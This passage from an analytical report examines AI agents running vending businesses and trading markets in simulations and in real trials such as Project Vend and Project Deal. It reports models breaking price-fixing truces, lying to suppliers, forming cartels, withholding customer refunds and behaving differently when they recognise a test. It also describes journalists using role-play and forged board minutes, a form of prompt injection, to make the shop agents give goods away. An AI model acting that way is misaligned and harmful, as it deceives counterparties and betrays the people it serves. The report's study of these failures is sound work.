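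| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The last row assumes that Sol had a solo score in July, when Opus 5's was the highest on record. In both pairs with models from different companies, the solo ranking reversed when the models competed. A developer choosing between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on solo results alone would have picked the one that lost.

Opus 5 earned about $4,200 less in the Arena than alone, but this difference does not measure its losses from exploitation, because the Arena adds competition and communication as well as betrayal. Opus 5 had to share its customers with two other machines, so it would probably have earned less even if its rivals had been honest and had never sent an email.

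Replaying recorded rivals would separate these effects. Andon Labs could save the rivals' prices and emails from one run and replay them unchanged to a new copy of the tested model. The copy would face equally low prices and equally persuasive messages, but the rivals would no longer respond to it. If it earned much more than the original did against live rivals, the live rivals' ability to adapt would be the likely reason. The replay would become less realistic as the copy's behaviour diverged from the original run, because the recorded emails would refer to things that had not happened. Replaying a few weeks at a time would limit this problem.

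Even the live rivals had not been tuned against each other. They could learn about each other during a run, but no one had trained Sol, for example, over hundreds of runs to find claims that Opus 5 or Kimi K3 would accept as true.

### After the first broken promise

Some agents noticed when a rival broke an agreement. In one message, Opus 4.8 told a competitor to restore its agreed prices, warned that the competitor would be the first to run out of money in a price war, and promised to keep its own prices unchanged. While Opus 4.8 waited for an answer, the competitor could keep taking its customers.

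Retaliating was easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma games, where the prompt listed every earlier choice. A vending machine operator has to notice a competitor's lower price among thousands of messages, decide whether it breaks their agreement, and judge whether a price war would hurt the competitor more than itself. Patience may be sensible, because a successful threat restores a profitable price and a price war may not.

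Kimi K3 went a week without learning that Opus 5 had dropped their agreement, which looks more like a failure to check. An agent that compares prices before relying on a promise can discover that the other side has broken it without being told. Opus 4.8's complaint shows that at least one agent in an earlier contest could tell that a rival had cut its prices.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, but it had 12 pairings with rivals (two in each of six runs), so each broken truce could have had a different victim. The count therefore does not establish whether any victim trusted Opus 5 again. It would be useful to measure what share of betrayed agents accepted another agreement with the same rival in the same run, and how much they lost the second time. A cheated agent might also keep the next agreement but check every day that its rival was complying, which would protect it nearly as well as refusing.

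### Whether ruthlessness paid

Misconduct did not guarantee a win, but it may have helped. Opus 5 broke the most promises in July and finished second, while Fable 5 started all the cartels in June and finished last. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and withheld customers' refunds, and it lost to a model that did neither. However, Sol's first move in July was a betrayal, and Opus 4.8 lost to Opus 4.7 despite behaving better.

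The models differ too much in ordinary business skill to isolate the effect of cheating. Withholding refunds is the only form of misconduct in the July contest with a clear dollar value. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic, a difference of about $108 per run. If Opus 5 had paid as much as Sol, it would have trailed Sol by about $500 instead of about $400, assuming customers bought the same amount.

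In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. A real shop that did this could lose customers to a nearby competitor or have their banks reverse the charges. In the Arena, rivals can punish a cheat, but customers mostly respond to price. Because mistreating customers costs less there than it would in a real market, the test probably overstates how well a model that has learned to do so would run a real business.

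Fabricated quotes could also become less effective with repetition. A supplier that has heard five false claims about a cheaper competitor could start asking for the competitor's written offer. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all lied to suppliers, which suggests a habit that a tuned supplier could exploit. For example, it could raise its opening price for any customer that always claims to have a better offer, then grant a discount that looks generous.

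### What the models knew about the test

A model that recognises it is in a simulation may cheat because it believes no one will get hurt. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but proposed a pricing agreement later in the same run. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination.

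Knowing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because it reasoned that collusion was probably against the rules, and it sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have programmed. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude on ethical grounds. A model that refuses only to avoid a penalty might collude in a real market if it expected no one to notice.

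In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated sessions apart from records of real use. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it distinguished real records from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a simulation, its behaviour changed only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring, although the experiment did not involve vending machines.

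Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News (*Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026) that current models have a good grasp of when people are training or testing them. He thought released models would be much harder to provoke into such scheming because developers give them further safety training. But Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that people should not assume a model is safe just because it cheats only in simulations. People can tell a video game from real life, but no one has established that a model running a business can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

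The developer's tests and the Arena can also give very different impressions of a model. About five days before the July results, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described it as the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit, meaning that its behavior came closest to what Anthropic intended. The card's capability tests do not include Vending-Bench. Both findings could be correct, because an audit of many situations can miss how a model behaves when its only goal is to earn more than two rivals.

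Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the subject, and striking results bring it attention. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines that the company had installed in the offices of AI and related companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson has urged every major company to build an AI-run copy of itself to find out how close it is to being replaced. Andon Labs also chooses which transcripts to publish, so a vivid quotation is weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves. Counts over complete runs, such as the 11 broken truces, are more informative, though they still depend on someone's judgment of what counted as a truce.

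The instructions are easy to vary and could matter a great deal, as one sentence about honesty did in the market for software tools. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests models that manage other models, an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Andon Labs could rerun the July contest with an instruction to keep agreements and make no false claims. Any drop in Opus 5's earnings would be an estimate of what its rivals, suppliers and customers had been losing to it, while unchanged earnings would mean that its 11 broken truces had gained it nothing.

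## Trials with real people, goods and money

The simulated customers in the vending-machine competitions responded mostly to price. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a real shop, its customers invented rules, forged documents and built on what had worked for one another. Anthropic has also run two markets in which agents traded its employees' belongings. These real-world trials were all small, but they offer some evidence on whether the weaknesses found in simulations also appear when the goods are real.

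### A shop that gave discounts to anyone who pressed it

The shop, called Project Vend, was running in Anthropic's San Francisco office by March 2025. Anthropic describes it as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler. In this trial the agent was the seller and its customers were the counterparties.

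Customers soon found that Claudius would lower a price if they argued with it. It handed out many discount codes, then let other customers cite those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The cubes began as one employee's joke and became a craze, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

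Some of the shop's other problems did not involve exploitation. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff refrigerator next to the shop.

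The discounts are also relevant to the claim that agents do not learn from losses. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. A shop that marks up its costs by a third and then takes 25% off sells at cost, so a discount for nearly everyone can wipe out the profit. Claudius agreed with the employee and announced a plan to drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

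Claudius seems to have noticed the problem and carried on, but it may have forgotten the plan. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase. It is unclear whether the context window included a record of the plan when Claudius went back to offering discounts.

Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. An agent can evidently refuse requests that sound dangerous and still give in to a customer who only wants a lower price. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree.

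### Repairs at Anthropic's own machines

For the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists several tools that address the earlier losses. They let Claudius always see what it had paid for each item, check prices with a web browser, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

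Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount cost it only part.

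These changes could easily cancel out. Suppose the shop gave 100 discounts of $1 and ten refunds of $4 before the change, at a total cost of $140. Giving 20 discounts and 30 refunds at the same amounts afterward would also cost $140. Anthropic thinks the business may have begun to make money despite its manager, and notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

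Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Earlier, Claudius had tended to immediately quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic made these changes at around the same time, so the results do not show how much each one helped. Anthropic also reports that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from customers asking for fewer discounts rather than from the agent handling requests better.

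The other tricks worked fairly well. When staff voted on a name for the new manager, one of them claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without evidence. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested "Big Dawg". Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Anthropic had added no special defences against this kind of manipulation. It concluded at the end of the phase that Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but that others could still easily take advantage of it.

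### Seventy journalists and a vending machine

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions of the shop. Its own staff had lost interest in attacking the agent, so it wanted new testers, and it also wanted an adversarial setting that it did not control. The Journal's Joanna Stern described the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried.

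The first version used Sonnet 3.7. While only a handful of journalists were in its Slack channel, Claudius kept strictly to its rules. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 colleagues, and its resistance weakened as more of them negotiated with it. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free, supposedly for one day. It then obeyed Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, when he told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and had to stop charging.

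Around the same time, journalists persuaded Claudius to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", as well as a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, the newsroom switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special requests. Long then came back with two forged documents. The first stated that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's employees. The second was the minutes of a board meeting, which stated that the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed the documents on to Cash, who accepted them after the two agents discussed them. PYMNTS's *The AI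 Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) counts this as the second time that journalists had talked all the prices down to zero.

### Why the repairs did not hold in the newsroom

The newer model and the manager had accompanied a large fall in discounts at Anthropic, but they only delayed the journalists. The manager was itself a weak point, because its authority existed only in text that the two agents read, and a customer could remove it with more text. The forged minutes were a form of prompt injection, because Long wrote them to look like an order from the shop's owners.

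The other repairs, such as showing Claudius what it had paid for an item and having it research prices before quoting them, were aimed at pricing mistakes. They do not help if Claudius believes that the board has forbidden it to charge. In the vote at Anthropic, Claudius had already caused trouble by accepting an unsupported claim about who was in charge, and the journalists used a more elaborate version of the same trick.

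The number of customers probably also mattered. Suppose each has a 5% chance of finding an argument that makes the agent give everything away. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 23% with five customers (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 97% with 70. One success is enough because the goods then become free for everyone. Stern writes that the journalists tried to outsmart Claudius together in small groups, which would raise the odds further. Simulated buyers that each start with a fresh context window can't build on one another's attempts.

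Anthropic and Andon Labs offered a different explanation, that the agent's context window may have filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and rules. The two explanations are compatible, because when dozens of customers argue for free snacks in a busy channel, their messages can make up much of what the agent reads, while the owner's instructions stay the same length.

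Long's second success is also relevant to whether agents keep losing to the same partner. Cash had ended the first giveaway itself. An experienced shopkeeper in that position would be suspicious of the next document from the same customer and would probably call the owner. However, Stern's account does not establish whether either agent had a record of who had caused the first giveaway. If neither did, keeping better records might have helped more than using a better model.

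Software could have blocked both giveaways by refusing any price below cost unless a person approved it, just as it can enforce a buyer's budget. At Anthropic, Claudius already needed a person's approval to buy anything. But the newsroom machine had no locks or sensors and relied on customers to pay honestly, so a price floor would have protected it only from people who were willing to deceive the agent but not to steal.

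### One market in four versions

Every sale in Project Vend had a person on one side, but in Project Deal, a classified-ads market, agents acted for both buyer and seller. Anthropic gave each of the 69 participants a budget of $100. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People then met and handed over the goods.

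Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time to compare models. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know about this difference.

The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is how often a difference at least that large would appear if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually take a result seriously when the p-value is below 0.05.

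| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The price effects are large relative to the goods' median price of $12. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, being represented by Haiku in every deal would have cost a participant about 2.7 × ($2.68 + $2.45), or $14, not counting any deals that Haiku failed to make.

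Opening prices seem to explain some of the gap, as they did in the short bargaining games. In one version of the trial, an Opus agent asked $60 for an employee's lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. The weaker buyer does not necessarily account for the whole $5.55 difference, because the averages cover different goods. The estimated difference for the same item is $2.45. The remaining $3.10 might be because Opus does especially well against Haiku, or because Haiku's users happened to buy more expensive things. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates could be too high, because agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have been better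 at finding good opportunities.

These results support the finding from simulated bargaining that an agent's earnings depend on the model it faces. Like the two prices for the bike, they do not demonstrate exploitation. The four markets ran simultaneously, so no agent could apply what it had learned about Haiku in one market to another.

The agents also sometimes bargained less aggressively than a profit-seeking seller would. The bike buyer's agent announced at the start that it could spend up to $100, yet the seller's agent asked for only about $75. The buyer might not have paid $100 for that bike, but a seller that had learned to use such announcements would have started with a higher price.

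### Whether people noticed a bad deal

People can replace an agent if they can tell that it is getting them poor deals. Anthropic surveyed participants before revealing which market was real and which model had represented them. It concluded that those with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. An average near 4 may not mean that the individual deals were fair. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, a weak agent's bad sales and bad purchases could offset each other in the average, even if its user had noticed both.

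The other questions don't have this problem. On a seven-point scale, people were 0.22 points more satisfied with deals that Opus made for them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.378). Anthropic also asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in the four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

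With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to agree for the result to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even if 61% of all users preferred what Opus got them, as in this sample, a survey this small would usually fail to detect that preference. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the disadvantage was not glaring, but some people may still have sensed it.

Preferring Haiku's results was not necessarily an error either. Most people care more about getting the right item than about a few dollars, so someone might reasonably prefer a batch of purchases that cost $10 more if it included the one thing they really wanted.

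Real customers would find a bad deal harder to spot than these participants did, because a person with one shopping assistant sees only one price. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets, so they could sometimes see the same item at two prices. Of those Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for a service like this, so a modest disadvantage may not put people off.

The vending machine's owners could easily tell that something was wrong because everything in it was suddenly free. A counterparty that wants to keep profiting from an agent has good reason to be less conspicuous. Overcharging by $2.45 on each purchase earns less per deal than emptying the machine, but it can continue for much longer before the principal intervenes.

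### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be tough, including one who wanted an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify which participants had given aggressive instructions, then compared those participants' results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, a difference also well within the range of chance.

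The agents followed instructions about style well. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent stayed in character throughout the market. An agent seems able to change its tone without changing the terms it accepts, so a user who hears a tough tone may wrongly conclude that the agent is bargaining well.

Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents does affect performance. The MIT competition, where participants refined their prompts beforehand, also suggests that prompts can matter. Project Deal's participants spoke to Claude once, for less than ten minutes, and could not revise their instructions after seeing how a negotiation went. Its result therefore applies to the offhand instructions that most users would probably give, and is weak evidence about a seller that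 tests hundreds of prompts and keeps the best.

Anthropic also did not report on instructions meant to protect the user, such as an order to collect three offers before buying. Such instructions change what an agent does rather than how it talks. They may be more likely to work, since waiting and checking procedures helped shopping agents on realistic websites.

### Choosing a book for someone else

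Project Deal could compare prices, but it had no independent measure of how much each person wanted what they got. Anthropic designed its next market, Project Swap, to provide one. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to one another and haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

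Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one the participant's agent would have made. The agent and the participant preferred the same book in 61% of pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

The agent's predictions are still not very accurate. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent was right about roughly 27 of them, while flipping a coin would get 22 or 23. When deciding whether to exchange one book for another, it would misjudge its principal's preference 39% of the time. If a reader prefers a history to a thriller but the agent believes the opposite, it may trade the history for the thriller. The trade is an improvement according to the agent's belief, but it leaves the reader worse off. No one has exploited the agent, and a better negotiator with the same belief would have made the same trade.

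According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and results across the market fell short of what was possible mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal had a similar cause, since that agent had apparently worked out what its principal liked without learning that he already owned one.

This finding is plausible and useful for a market of cooperative colleagues. It suggests that another five minutes of questions might help the user more than better bargaining would. The relative value of the two could differ where sellers are trying to deceive. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants has less basis for resisting a persuasive description, such as the rewritten ones that won sales in the mock store. Gaps in an agent's knowledge may therefore harm its user both through honest mistakes and through sellers who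 exploit the uncertainty.

Anthropic reran these markets and found, as in Project Deal, that the model mattered more than the instructions. It did many more runs this time, dozens for each trading floor, but the participants were again Anthropic employees and their agents again ran on Claude.

### How hard the other side was trying

The trials differ most in how much the counterparties wanted to win. Participants in Project Deal had some interest in good prices, because the value of the gift card they received at the end depended on what their agents had bought and sold. But nobody could earn anything by finding a weakness in another person's agent and sending their own agent back to exploit it. The participants were also volunteers who would see each other at work the next day. One told Claude that it was important for colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler.

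Project Deal's software gave agents their turns at random, so a seller could not gain an advantage by replying faster than the others. The trial therefore could not show whether sellers would profit from first-proposal bias among real users' agents.

The losses in Deal and Swap are therefore probably close to the minimum that a weaker or poorly informed agent would cost its user. Project Vend is closer to a market with determined opponents. Its customers dealt with the same agent for weeks or months, saw which arguments worked and tried again, much like the tuned opponents in the bargaining experiments. They made far fewer attempts than an automatic search would, but they could also invent ploys involving a Soviet vending machine or a board of directors, which a search limited to prices and ordinary sales talk could not find.

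In other respects the newsroom trial probably exaggerates the danger. Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the agent, and they got an entertaining article out of its failure. A customer who forged board minutes to get free goods from an ordinary shop would risk prosecution. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models by attacking them, told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic gives its users. The loss was also small, about $15 per journalist.

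None of the trials included a human doing the agent's job for comparison. No person ran the same refrigerator under the same pressure, and no version of Project Deal had employees haggle for themselves. A human shopkeeper would surely have kept charging for snacks, but it is much less obvious that people would have sold their old bikes and books for more than Haiku did, since many dislike haggling with colleagues.

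The models in Project Vend and Project Deal all date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the newsroom trial with a 2026 model. Andon Labs may be able to provide better evidence. Fortune reports that it has since opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, where an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers to handle store operations. Strangers who shop there have no reason to be kind to the agent and can return as often as they like. Andon Labs could measure how often they get a price below the first one asked, and how long it takes other customers to try the arguments that worked.
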